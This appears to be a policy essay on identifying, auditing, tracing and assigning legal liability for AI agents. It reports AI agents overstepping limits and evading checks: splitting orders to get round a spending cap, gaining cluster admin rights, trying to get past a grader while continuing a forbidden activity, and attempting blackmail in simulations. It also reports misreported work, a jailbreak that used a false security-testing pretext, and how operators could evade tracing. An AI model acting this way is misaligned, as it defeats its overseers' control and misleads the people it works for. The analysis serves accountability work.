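A simpler form of the same idea lets a website identify whose agent is visiting. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its website, and the agent signs each request with the matching secret key. Perplexity's browser could send the same user-agent string as Chrome because anyone can copy a string, but nobody can sign as Google without Google's secret key. A signed request would have shown Amazon that the visitor was Perplexity's agent, but not which customer had sent it or what that customer had authorised.

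A signature also doesn't identify the key's owner. A *registry* can do so by listing keys or identifiers alongside the party responsible for each. The registry proposed by Blycha and colleagues would do roughly this for legal authority. Listing every instance would be impractical, since the firm's forty may be gone by evening, so a public registry would do better to list operators and their keys. It would then have the same weaknesses as the register of companies, including out-of-date entries and shell companies. Technology vendors are already building registries of agents for use inside organisations, but an outsider like the valve maker can't consult those.

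### Where standards and adoption stand

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to turn these ideas into common practice. In February 2026, it announced an initiative that supports industry-led standards, openly developed protocols, and research on agents' security and identity (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*).

That month *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposed starting with agents inside organisations, where the operator can see and control both the agents and the systems they use, and left out external agents from untrusted sources. This is a sensible place to start, but it does not cover the valve maker's case, because a stranger's agent ordered the 2,000 valves.

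NIST received more than 600 responses, and on 27 October it published ten design principles that cover consumers' agents as well. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It still has to run demonstrations and write the practical guide for firms.

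Practice seems well behind the principles. NIST's *Back to the Future* says that people now commonly give agents their personal passwords and other credentials. The service then logs everything the agent does under the person's name, so its records can't show which of them acted. Many other agents use long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who obtains them. NIST expects this to continue among consumers until the secure method is also the easy one. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* reported that the US government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

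Some basic concepts are also unsettled. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Participants discussed how existing standards have blurred the distinction between the identity of a piece of software and that of one running instance of it. If the bathroom firm's suppliers identified only the software, the firm's forty instances would look like a single visitor.

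### What an audit trail has to contain

Credentials show what an agent was allowed to do. To find out what it did, investigators need an *audit trail*, a record from which they can reconstruct its actions and the authority for them. Nian and colleagues divide the requirements into five dimensions, each of which can fail while the other four hold:

| Dimension | Question for the auditor | What the record of a valve order needs |
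|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The supplier, quantity, price and reply |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Blocked attempts, retries, approvals and hand-offs between agents |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Every fact that a rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the person who asked to the agent that ordered |
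| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

Existing tools are especially weak at recording context. Suppose a $5,000 cap blocks the purchasing agent's order for $6,000, and the agent places two $3,000 orders instead. A log of completed orders shows two ordinary purchases. Only a record of the blocked attempt would reveal that the agent got round the cap.

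Checking whether orders followed the rules can also fail in a way that more of the same logging won't fix. If the firm requires the director's approval for new suppliers, an auditor may find that an order complied, that it broke the rule, or that nobody can tell. Nian and colleagues prove that compliance with a rule becomes undecidable if the log omits a fact the rule depends on. A firm could record a million orders in great detail and still be unable to show that the director approved any of them, because its log has no place to record approvals.

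### How chained hashes reveal tampering

Whoever keeps a log may have a reason to change it. One protection uses a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. Changing even one letter of the text gives a completely different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. In a chained log, each code also depends on the one before:

code for entry *n* = hash(entry *n* + code for entry *n* − 1)

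Suppose someone changes entry 212 of the firm's 500-entry log from "not approved" to "approved". The code stored with that entry no longer matches it. If the forger replaces that code, the code for entry 213 is wrong, because it was calculated from the old code for entry 212. The forger would therefore have to replace every code from entry 212 to entry 500.

A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate all 289 codes in well under a second, so the chain protects the log only if someone else holds one of the later codes. If the firm sends its latest code to an outside auditor every evening, the auditor will see that the altered log no longer produces that code. Similarly, Nian and colleagues rank digitally signed records above merely chained ones because outsiders can check signed records without relying on the system that wrote them.

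The entries can still be false, and an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends keeping records where the agent can't reach them and treating the agent's own account as a claim, not as evidence. The log of the system that receives an action is a better record because the agent doesn't write it.

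Delay is not much of a reason to leave such records out. Nian and colleagues tested a system that checks each action beforehand and writes a tamper-evident record, and it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. For a fleet of 200 agents taking 12,000 actions an hour in total, that is about half a second per agent per hour. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed protected records against tampering. They also found 617 security problems in six prominent open-source projects, which bears indirectly on logging because a log is hard to trust if the system around it is insecure.

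### Article 12 and its limits

The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and operators must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the oversight rules in Article 14 and, like those rules, probably don't cover routine purchasing.

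The article mostly lets the provider decide what the log contains. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data, and it doesn't mention chained hashes or signatures. A lender's agent could probably comply with a log that records every decision but doesn't show which sub-agent made it.

Six months may also be too short. Anthropic searched old transcripts and found one incident more than six months after it happened. By then, an operator that kept records only for the legal minimum period could have deleted the evidence.

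American guidance is voluntary so far. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) asks organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents to collect and retain evidence and to coordinate with affected parties. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to examine how its logging guidance should change for AI, and may develop common practices for tracing what AI systems do.

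### Tracing an agent that carries no identifier

The agent that ordered the 2,000 valves had no credential and shared no log with anyone. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace such an agent afterwards if it runs on a hosted model. The method gives the victim, who can't tell which account the agent uses, something the vendor can match to one of its many sessions.

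Tracing an agent with a planted code requires an authorised party, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, that can put text in front of the agent. If the agent's operator isn't trying to hide, a made-up reference number is enough. For example, a valve maker's support desk could mention case RMA-7T4Q19 in its next reply to the agent. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the number appears in the log kept by the model's vendor, who searches for it in sessions from the few minutes around the reply. In the researchers' tests with conversations, this search found every planted code. Ordinary software can remove a code before it reaches the model, for example by summarising a web page, so the code's position on the page matters.

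For operators who may be hiding, Chocron and colleagues plant features of meaning and style instead. In a conversation, the authorised party might secretly choose five features from a list of thirty, such as a certain tone or habit of speech, and write messages that have them. The vendor then looks for sessions in which at least three of the five appear. Each feature is common on its own, but the combination is less so. Results for five planted features were:

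| Setting | Planted sessions found | Unrelated sessions falsely matched | Planted sessions found when an informed operator tries to avoid tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% |

An informed operator here is one who knows the full list of possible features but not which five the authorised party chose. The method still works well against such an operator on web pages, but it fails about four times in five in conversations. This is a serious weakness because scams happen in conversations.

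False matches are a problem even when the operator takes no countermeasures. If the vendor is handling 10,000 unrelated conversations during the search, a false-match rate of 1.5% produces about 150 false matches alongside the session the authorised party wants. Any given match then has less than a 1% chance of being the right one. A stricter setting, which plants nine features and requires six, cuts the false matches to about 20 but finds only 79% of the true sessions. Even at that setting, a match has only about a 4% chance of being right.

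Repeating the test would greatly reduce the number of false matches. If the authorised party can reach the agent again and plants a fresh set of features, an unrelated account has to match twice. At the looser setting, the 150 false matches fall to two or three if the errors in the two rounds are independent, and the search still finds about 93% of the true matches. The errors may not be fully independent, because someone whose ordinary conversations match once may be more likely to match again.

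The percentages also come from fairly artificial tests. A model wrote the conversations, and the false-match rate for hacking tasks rests on only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the planted examples were longer than the unrelated ones, which may have made them easier to find. A large vendor could have far more than 10,000 sessions open at once. The evidence justifies a trial on a vendor's real logs, but not suspending an account because of one match.

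### What a vendor can see

A vendor's log can add a lot to what the targets of an attack can see for themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers, whom it believed the Chinese government sponsored, had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Each target could see at most an intruder in its own systems, but Anthropic could see that the intrusions were part of one campaign and could read the hackers' instructions. No target could have learned from its own records that the hackers had told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified affected organisations.

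Anthropic found this campaign itself, so nobody had to plant anything. But its log led only to accounts, and Anthropic had to infer who controlled them. The log also didn't reliably show what the hackers had taken. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, so a target would have to check its own systems to find out.

Chocron and colleagues also mention a lone operator who broke into several Mexican government bodies using both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so neither company's log would have contained the whole attack. Under the tracing protocol, the authorised party can send the same search to every participating vendor, so it at least doesn't need to know beforehand which one to ask.

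### Privacy and anonymous speech

Measures that make agents easier to trace also make their users easier to watch. Flanagan points out that an agent's activity can reveal what someone is trying to achieve as well as what they did. A browsing history shows that a person looked at several airlines, while an agent's instructions might show that the person has a medical condition, can't spend much and wants to reach a job interview without their employer finding out. If an agent uses the same identifier with every service, those services can combine their data about its user.

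A service often needs proof of authority rather than a name. The valve maker has to know that somebody at the bathroom firm approved the order and that the firm will pay, but it doesn't need to know who the director is. South and colleagues describe credentials that let people reveal only the facts a particular transaction requires, and suggest separate ones for work and private life. Tracing an action afterwards protects privacy even better in one respect, because ordinary users don't have to identify themselves in advance. But it depends on vendors keeping detailed logs of everyone's sessions, which Chan and colleagues warn attackers could steal and governments could demand.

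Rules for tracing agents to their operators can make anonymous speech harder to protect. A person might use an agent to publish criticism of an employer or a government, and a rule that lets Scott Shambaugh find the operator of the agent that attacked him could also let an employer find a whistleblower. Requiring a court order before a vendor reveals a name is a reasonable safeguard where courts are independent, but it does not protect a dissident whose government controls the courts.

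It therefore makes sense to require identifiers for some activities and not others. Chan and colleagues would focus on large financial transactions and contacting people, and would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with lower limits. Payments are the easier case because banks already identify their customers. A requirement for contacting people needs much more care because it would cover political messages as well as scam calls.

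### False accusations

Attribution can lead to an innocent person because a thief used their account, a fraudster copied their agent's ID, or a search produced a false match. Chan and colleagues add that this person may lack the money or expertise to show what went wrong, especially if everybody trusts the system. They recommend never treating an ID as conclusive evidence on its own.

The amount of evidence needed should depend on what the vendor plans to do with it. If a vendor finds 20 matching accounts, someone could review each session, and most of the false matches would probably be obvious because those users would be doing something unrelated to the valve scam, such as asking for recipes. Slowing down a suspicious session for an hour does limited harm if the vendor is wrong, but giving the police a name can do a lot of harm, so that step should require separate evidence that the account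 holder was in control, such as login records. Chocron and colleagues likewise want a human to review each match before anyone acts on it, and stricter settings where a mistake would do serious harm.

### Vendors' power

The tracing protocol makes vendors more powerful, because only they can search the logs. A vendor could ignore a request, answer it slowly or run its own searches for a government it wants to please. Chocron and colleagues assume an honest vendor and leave a compromised one out of their analysis. Their protocol does require the vendor to accept requests only from authorised parties, record them for later audit and keep unrelated conversations private, but these safeguards mainly restrain the people making requests. Someone outside the vendor would have to audit all its searches, including those nobody requested, to guard against abuse by the vendor itself.

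Vendors also have a conflict of interest when the agent is their own. The TechRadar article says that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach by one of its agents. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days. The writer works for a security company and has an interest in making the problem look urgent. Still, in both cases the vendor was also the operator and had all the records, so a legal deadline for telling victims would have helped Australia more than a better method of tracing.

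### Models without a vendor

Anyone who wants to avoid these measures can run an openly available model on their own computer. Such models are increasingly capable. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models and noted that people can use and modify them without the developer's oversight. Watermarks, hidden signals in a model's output, don't solve the problem, because people can remove or forge them, and at best they show which model produced a text, not who was using it.

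Chocron and colleagues reply that most capable agents still use hosted models, even when criminals operate them, because hosting is convenient and gives access to the best models. Many people also use open models through hosting companies, which keep accounts and can keep logs just as OpenAI or Anthropic can. This reliance on hosting is a good reason to build the tracing system now, but it may not last. If open models become good enough for fraud, criminals won't need the best models, and a working tracing system would give them a reason to leave hosted services.

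Honest people run their own models too, and they could lose access to services that start to demand IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest issuing IDs automatically and for free, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections. That would let hobbyists identify their agents, though criminals could still run agents without IDs.

When an agent won't identify itself, investigators have to rely on the other services it or its operator uses. Whoever ordered the 2,000 valves had to rent a warehouse, and will need a bank account to accept anything other than cash for them. The warehouse owner and the bank can each ask for a name, regardless of which model wrote the email. An agent that only publishes insults may need only a free web host and an email address, so its victim may never find out who ran it.

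## Liability: who answers, and whether an agent can be sanctioned

Once the operator is found, the valve maker can recover its $30,000 only if a court holds the operator responsible for what the agent did and the operator has the money. Judges can hold an operator responsible on several grounds, most of which they developed for cases involving employees, products and careless businesses.

### How present law reaches the people behind an agent

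In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Under the policy on another page of the site, Air Canada didn't pay such claims after travel, and the airline refused. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It answered that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot.

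The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and nobody in the case doubted whose chatbot it was. But it is a reasonable guide to what would happen if the bathroom firm's agent accepted a bad price. The firm would probably have to honour the deal, because it chose to negotiate through the agent.

In later cases, courts have also looked for a person or company behind the software, sometimes its vendor and sometimes its user. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, whose software screens candidates, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court treated the shopping assistant as a tool and the user as the one gaining access.

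Even a careful employer must also pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but not for conduct unrelated to the job. In 1995 California's Supreme Court held that a hospital wasn't liable on this ground for a technician's sexual assault on a patient. A software agent has no private life, so its operator would find it harder to argue that the agent was acting for its own purposes. MJ Rathbun's operator might still try, since the attack on Shambaugh didn't benefit the operator.

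O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud. Software that has no legal duties can't commit one. To apply the rule to software, a court would have to pretend that it could, or change the rule.

A claim for negligent supervision avoids this, because it concerns the employer's own carelessness. In 1983 Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a landlord who had given an apartment manager a passkey without properly checking his background. The manager, who had a criminal record, used the key to enter a tenant's home and rape her. If the bathroom firm gave its agent the bank login without testing it, or went home on Friday with no spending limit in place, a victim could make a similar argument. But the victim would have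 to prove what a careful firm would have done, largely from records that the firm holds.

Product liability applies to the developer. Under a new EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and a court can presume it was defective if its complexity makes a defect too hard to prove. In the United States, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could bring product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. These rules mainly concern injury and damaged property. The EU directive gives no rights to companies, and American courts generally don't award damages in product cases for purely financial loss. A firm left with 2,000 useless valves would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which very likely caps what the vendor owes.

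### Standards that don't depend on intention

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or meant. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that people could escape liability under such rules by using AI, because agents don't have intentions the way humans do. Suppose the purchasing agent gets a discount by inventing a rival quote. This could be fraud if a human buyer did it, but the agent may have no intention that a court would recognise, and the purchasing director didn't know about the lie.

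Ayres and Balkin propose judging software agents by objective standards, which the law already applies to people in many areas. A court can presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions, ask whether it took reasonable care, or impose *strict liability*, under which care is no defence. The agent pays nothing under any of these standards. Ayres and Balkin regard the people who design, deploy and use AI as the real parties, so judging the agent by an objective standard means requiring those people to reduce the risks it creates.

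In American defamation law, a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If Shambaugh counted as a public figure and Rathbun's post was false, he might have lost even if he had sued the operator, because the operator claims not to have read the post. Ayres and Balkin argue that the rule exists to keep people from being frightened out of public debate, and that a program can't be frightened. They would treat a defamatory output more like a defect in a product and ask what each company in the chain did to prevent it.

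The approach seems right for most harms, but it depends on what counts as "reasonable care". Courts often look at what other firms do, and some firms have already stopped having people review their agents' code. If that becomes normal, an operator can defend itself by saying that everyone else does the same. Judges don't have to accept this defense. In a 1932 American case, a court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried them.

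Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reach a similar result in a different way. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They conclude that attributing the conduct to people in this way serves the practical purpose of making AI a legal person, without doing so.

### What a sanction has to cost

A rule can be fair and still deter nobody. Economists usually put the condition for deterrence like this:

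chance of being caught × sanction > gain

If an operator stands to gain $10,000 from a scheme and has a 90% chance of being caught, meaning that it bears the sanction, any sanction above $11,111 makes the scheme unprofitable on average. At a 5% chance, the sanction has to exceed $200,000. An operator with $50,000 can't lose more than that, so a larger fine adds no deterrence. No fine will deter this operator unless its chance of being caught is above 20%.

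Covert conduct affects the formula by lowering that chance, which is the product of several others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone notices the harm, a 20% chance that investigators can then trace it to the operator, and a 50% chance that a court can enforce its judgment. The combined chance is 5%. Doubling the chance of tracing the operator would halve the necessary sanction to $100,000.

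Copying an agent can make a scheme easier or harder to deter. Suppose an operator runs the scheme through forty copies, each of which makes $10,000 and has a 5% chance of being caught. If those chances are independent, investigators have an 87% chance of catching at least one copy. If that copy leads them to the other thirty-nine, for example because a vendor's log shows that all forty ran on one account, a total sanction of about $459,000 is enough to offset the $400,000 gain on average. But the copies probably share a method of hiding, which either works for all of them or fails for all of them. The chance of catching any then stays at 5%, and the sanction needed rises to $8 million.

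The formula describes someone who wants the gain. Liability can also reduce accidents if it makes precautions worth buying. Suppose weekend monitoring costs a firm $5,000 a year and cuts the chance of a $100,000 loss to someone else from 20% to 5%. It prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so the firm ought to buy it. If victims collect half the time, monitoring saves the firm $7,500 in expected liability, and a firm that considers only its own costs will buy it. If they collect 5% of the time, monitoring saves $750, and the same firm will leave the agent unmonitored on weekends.

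### The argument for algorithmic corporations

*How to Count AIs* holds that sanctions on humans will leave too much undeterred even when courts can find the right human. Its three authors, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, summarise their case in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents pursue goals of their own, by means that their principals often can't predict or prevent.
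2. Liability for principals therefore leaves many harms undeterred.
3. Agents respond to incentives, so a sanction that gets in the way of an agent's goals will change what it does.
4. Such a sanction works only if it falls on a unit whose members share the same goals.
5. Every agent needs resources, above all computing power, whatever its goals are.
6. If agents can hold resources only through registered companies, those companies will come to act as units with coherent goals.

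One proposal is that agents should act through *algorithmic corporations*, or A-corps, which humans own and AI agents run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities and could normally lose only what they had invested.

The bathroom firm might set up an A-corp for its purchasing and put $100,000 into it. The firm would give the managing agent a digital certificate, in effect a secret key proving that the agent acts for the company. The manager could then issue narrower permissions to the other instances, letting one request quotes and another spend up to $100. This resembles the delegated credentials South and colleagues designed, but adds a legal rule that whatever an agent does with a valid permission is the company's own act. The company therefore can't argue, as an employer sometimes can, that the agent was acting outside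 its job.

A public registry would list each company's owners, its public keys and the limits on each permission. A valve maker's software could check an order against it in milliseconds. *How to Count AIs* predicts that many businesses will demand such checks but argues that demand won't be enough. Pedestrians can't choose which companies' delivery robots they encounter, some agents will present false credentials, and money launderers prefer customers who can't be identified. The paper therefore proposes that agents eventually be required to register before taking significant actions, and that businesses be required to check. A business that failed to check might share liability for any resulting harm.

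A certificate works much better for contracts than for harms outside them. In the paper's description, an act legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate. An agent needs to sign an order for valves, but it can break into a server or publish an insult without signing anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials. An A-corp's agent would have good reason to leave the certificate off an illegal act, and investigators would then have to trace the agent by the usual methods.

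### Whether principals are powerless

The argument's first step is well supported. OpenAI hadn't asked for the July intrusion, and *How to Count AIs* cites simulations in which models attempted blackmail.

The paper's second step is that making a human pay doesn't deter harm the human couldn't practicably have prevented. This doesn't quite follow, because an operator who can't predict what an agent will do can still decide how many to run, what they may spend and whether to use them at all. Strict liability affects all of those decisions. A firm that keeps tigers can't predict when one will bite, but it will keep fewer if it has to pay for every bite.

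The paper's comparison with violent employees is fairer, since a legal system that could punish only the employers would be worse than one that could also punish the employees. So sanctions on agents would be worth having if they worked, even though holding humans liable can do more than the paper suggests.

### Whether agents respond to sanctions

The paper argues that a legal penalty can influence an agent even if, as critics may object, the agent can't fear a fine or feel pain. Agents already try another route when a tool fails, and they could adjust to a penalty in the same way. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib built an online simulation in which sceptics can change the penalties and watch models adapt. The simulation shows that models can take a penalty into account when told about it, but it doesn't show that an agent at work will give up its task to avoid a lawsuit next year.

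The July agents provide better, though mixed, evidence. They responded to the threat of a sanction by trying to get past the grader, but they carried on with the forbidden activity. In terms of the deterrence formula, they tried to lower the chance of being caught instead of giving up the gain. Human criminals do this too, but thousands of agents can look for a way round the grader at the same time.

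It is also doubtful that agents' goals last long enough for sanctions to deter them. The paper imagines two Claude instances, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen, and admits it's hard to say whether they would cooperate or compete. An instance that orders valves this morning may have no goal beyond the order and may not exist tonight. The prospect of a judgment in March can't deter it unless it cares what happens to the company afterwards.

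*How to Count AIs* answers that the company survives its instances. The instances running the company in March would lose the money, so managers that put it at risk would tend not to last. But this effect depends on who can use the money. A footnote concedes that the human owner could take all the assets as dividends and close the company, or could let the agents spend some of the assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. If the agents never control any surplus, confiscating it is mostly a fine on the owner, which the law can already impose.

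### Whether scarce computing power makes agents police one another

An agent needs computing power to run, and with more of it can run more copies and think for longer. According to the paper, the managing agent therefore has a strong reason to guard the company's resources. If it gives full control to an agent with different goals, that agent can spend everything or commit a crime for which the company is liable. The Istanbul instance might first let the Copenhagen one only compare taxi prices, then give it more control as it proved reliable. Managers that choose badly will bankrupt their companies, so the surviving companies will be those whose agents work towards the same ends, without a regulator having to work out which agents share goals.

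This is an ingenious way round the problem of counting agents, but it relies on several assumptions that may not hold, including that agents will do the checking. The teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied neglected checking even though their agents shared a model and a task, so a shared interest wasn't enough by itself. An A-corp's manager might, however, learn to appoint a safety lead.

The paper also assumes that agents can get computing power only by paying for it through a registered company. It compares stolen weights in a folder to DNA in a test tube, harmless until somebody runs them. It expects sellers of computing power to prefer A-corps, because a contract with one is enforceable. But in July OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster without buying anything, and a person can run an open model on a home computer. Scarce computing power gives the law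 the most leverage over agents that need a large, steady supply from a commercial data centre, whose operators are also among the easier ones to find.

The selection argument is also weaker than it seems, because bankruptcy removes companies whose agents work against one another but not those whose agents cooperate perfectly in fraud, unless victims catch them often enough. An A-corp that makes $10,000 from each fraud, with a 5% chance of having to pay $50,000, gains $7,500 per fraud on average, so it will grow faster than an honest rival.

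Limited liability makes this worse. The paper replies that courts can make owners pay personally if they put too little money into a company, and that registration costs will discourage people from setting up thousands of them. It cites *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), but that case offers little reassurance. Carlton had allegedly split a New York taxi business into ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. When one of the cabs ran over Walkovszky, the state's highest court held that thin insurance alone did not make Carlton personally liable. An agent could do the paperwork for a thousand such companies in an afternoon. Requiring a minimum amount of capital for each A-corp would help, but the paper does not specify the amount.

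### Crime, escape and loss of control

The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies without human controllers would prosper first in crime and terrorism, because having nobody to arrest helps most there. They could also move to whichever country regulated them least. *How to Count AIs* replies that A-corps would have identified owners, and that a large country could refuse unregistered agents access to its markets and computing power. This addresses the worry when an A-corp's real owners are on the register. It does less about criminals, who would use straw owners or not register, though they can already do that today.

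Schiavi, who proposed that every public agent should have a human-of-record, sees legal personhood for AI as a way for humans to escape responsibility. Air Canada's defence suggests that companies would use it that way if they could. *How to Count AIs* addresses this concern by proposing that owners stay liable for what they order and for carelessly building a harmful system. But owners would still gain some protection. If the bathroom firm runs its purchasing agent directly, a court can take the firm's factory to pay for the agent's torts, whereas if it runs the agent through an A-corp with $100,000, the victim can normally take only what is in the A-corp. The paper defends this limit as an incentive to register, so victims would have to accept a smaller pool of assets to claim against in return for knowing whose assets they are.

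Shruti Rajagopalan raises a historical objection in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years the law has treated some nonhuman things as persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Each acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp has a human owner but doesn't need a human officer. The owner may be no more able than a shareholder to explain a bad contract, and explanation is part of accountability.

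Another fear is that A-corps would gradually take control of the economy away from people. The paper replies that the profits from automation may otherwise go to a few AI companies, whereas governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds, and people would still vote. This is a decent reply about inequality but a weaker one about control, because a government that depends on A-corps for most of its revenue may find it hard to restrain them. The paper also considers an agent that behaves well until it is powerful enough not to. The hope is that the other A-corps, which profit from trade and order, would help to stop it. Nobody can test that in advance, and fines would not restrain an agent strong enough to ignore them.

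### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a companies bill on 29 May 2026, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* (2026). El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* reports that Article 14 recognises "automated companies", which AI agents can run without human staff. Under the bill, each such company must include the word "Automatizada" in its name and is liable with its own assets for harm its agents cause.

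In CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib say the bill's basic idea is right but object that it lacks two essential things, a registry of keys and disclosure of owners. Without them, a victim may not be able to tell which company's agent caused the harm. The objection about ownership may be slightly too harsh. Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026) quotes officials who say that automated companies keep all the duties of ordinary ones, and that the bill's blockchain-based organisations would have to identify everyone who ultimately benefits from them. But none of those duties connects a particular email or payment to a particular company.

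Argentine critics worried more about who would pay. La Nación's *Senado* quotes Ricardo Nissen, a former companies regulator, who told senators that the bill's main purpose was to let business owners answer for nothing. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* describes an analysis by University of Buenos Aires researchers, who warned that people too far removed from the consequences have less reason to supervise.

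The government backed down in August. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, ruled out companies with no human participation and promised that someone would have to take responsibility. The newspaper describes the responsible party as a natural or a legal person. If another company can fill the role, a victim may find that neither company can pay. El Cronista reported later that month that the new wording would require identifiable humans.

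The companies bill is not law. El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026) reports that Congress can consider only eleven listed subjects in its December session, and the bill isn't one of them. Unless the government adds it, senators can't return to it before 2027.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

The approaches discussed so far rely on consequences that come after the harm. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, instead propose that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions, even when their principals ask for them. Such an agent would refuse at any hour, whether or not anyone was likely to catch it. A developer could also give every copy the same disposition.

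The proposal needs a law for the agents to follow, but the law imposes duties only on persons. O'Keefe and colleagues would make agents "legal actors" with duties but no rights, so they couldn't own property or sue. The alternative is to say that an agent breaks the law whenever a human who did the same thing would. O'Keefe thinks this test will become unworkable as agents do things no human can, such as erasing their own memories or dealing with hundreds of people at once. It also wouldn't work for a rule written only for agents, such as a ban on copying themselves without permission, because no human could break it. If agents had duties of their own, a court could find that an agent had committed a tort and then apply the ordinary rule that the employer pays.

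It is difficult to make agents obey the law. Many of the July agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits and went ahead anyway. People who want a criminal agent can and will retrain an open model to ignore the law. The law also isn't always clear. Amazon and Perplexity, for example, have argued for a year about whether a shopping assistant may log in to a website. An agent would be useless if it refused everything that might be illegal, but refusing only clear crimes would let many violations through. Obeying the law also wouldn't stop an agent from buying ten years' supply of valves, which is legal.

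### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

A more familiar alternative is to make operators or developers pay for the harm their agents cause, whether or not they were careless, and to require them to carry insurance, as many countries do with drivers. A victim wouldn't have to show what the agent intended or what a careful firm would have done. An operator with $50,000 could still compensate someone who lost $200,000 if its insurance covered the loss.

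It makes sense for operators to pay for harm caused by how they use an agent, because they choose its task and permissions. Developers are better placed to pay for harm caused by a fault in the model, because they can correct it for everyone. The simplest rule for victims would let them claim from the operator's insurer without first finding out where the fault lay. The insurer could then pursue the developer.

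Insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful, since someone else pays for the damage. Insurers deal with this by charging careless customers more or refusing them. An insurer might offer the bathroom firm a lower premium for a weekly spending cap, logs that the agent can't alter and a tested way to stop it on a Sunday. This would be a useful form of supervision, because an insurer sees claims from thousands of firms and would learn which precautions work.

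Copied agents pose a problem for insurers that cars don't, because one fault can affect every copy at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 loss. The expected total is $1 million a year, so a fair premium is $1,000 per firm, plus costs. If the losses are independent, there will be about ten a year, and an insurer with $2 million could cover them in all but about two years in a thousand. But if every firm runs the same model and one fault hits them all, there will be no claims in most years and $100 million in claims in one year in a hundred. The fair premium is the same, but the insurer needs fifty times as much in reserve.

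Insurers seem aware of this sort of risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard policy wording to exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. A legal requirement to insure would be hard to meet if nobody sold the policies, so governments might have to take on the largest losses or make the industry share them. The United States has done both in some form for nuclear power since 1957. A large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to collect damages. The law professor Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay for the risk while a court can still make them.

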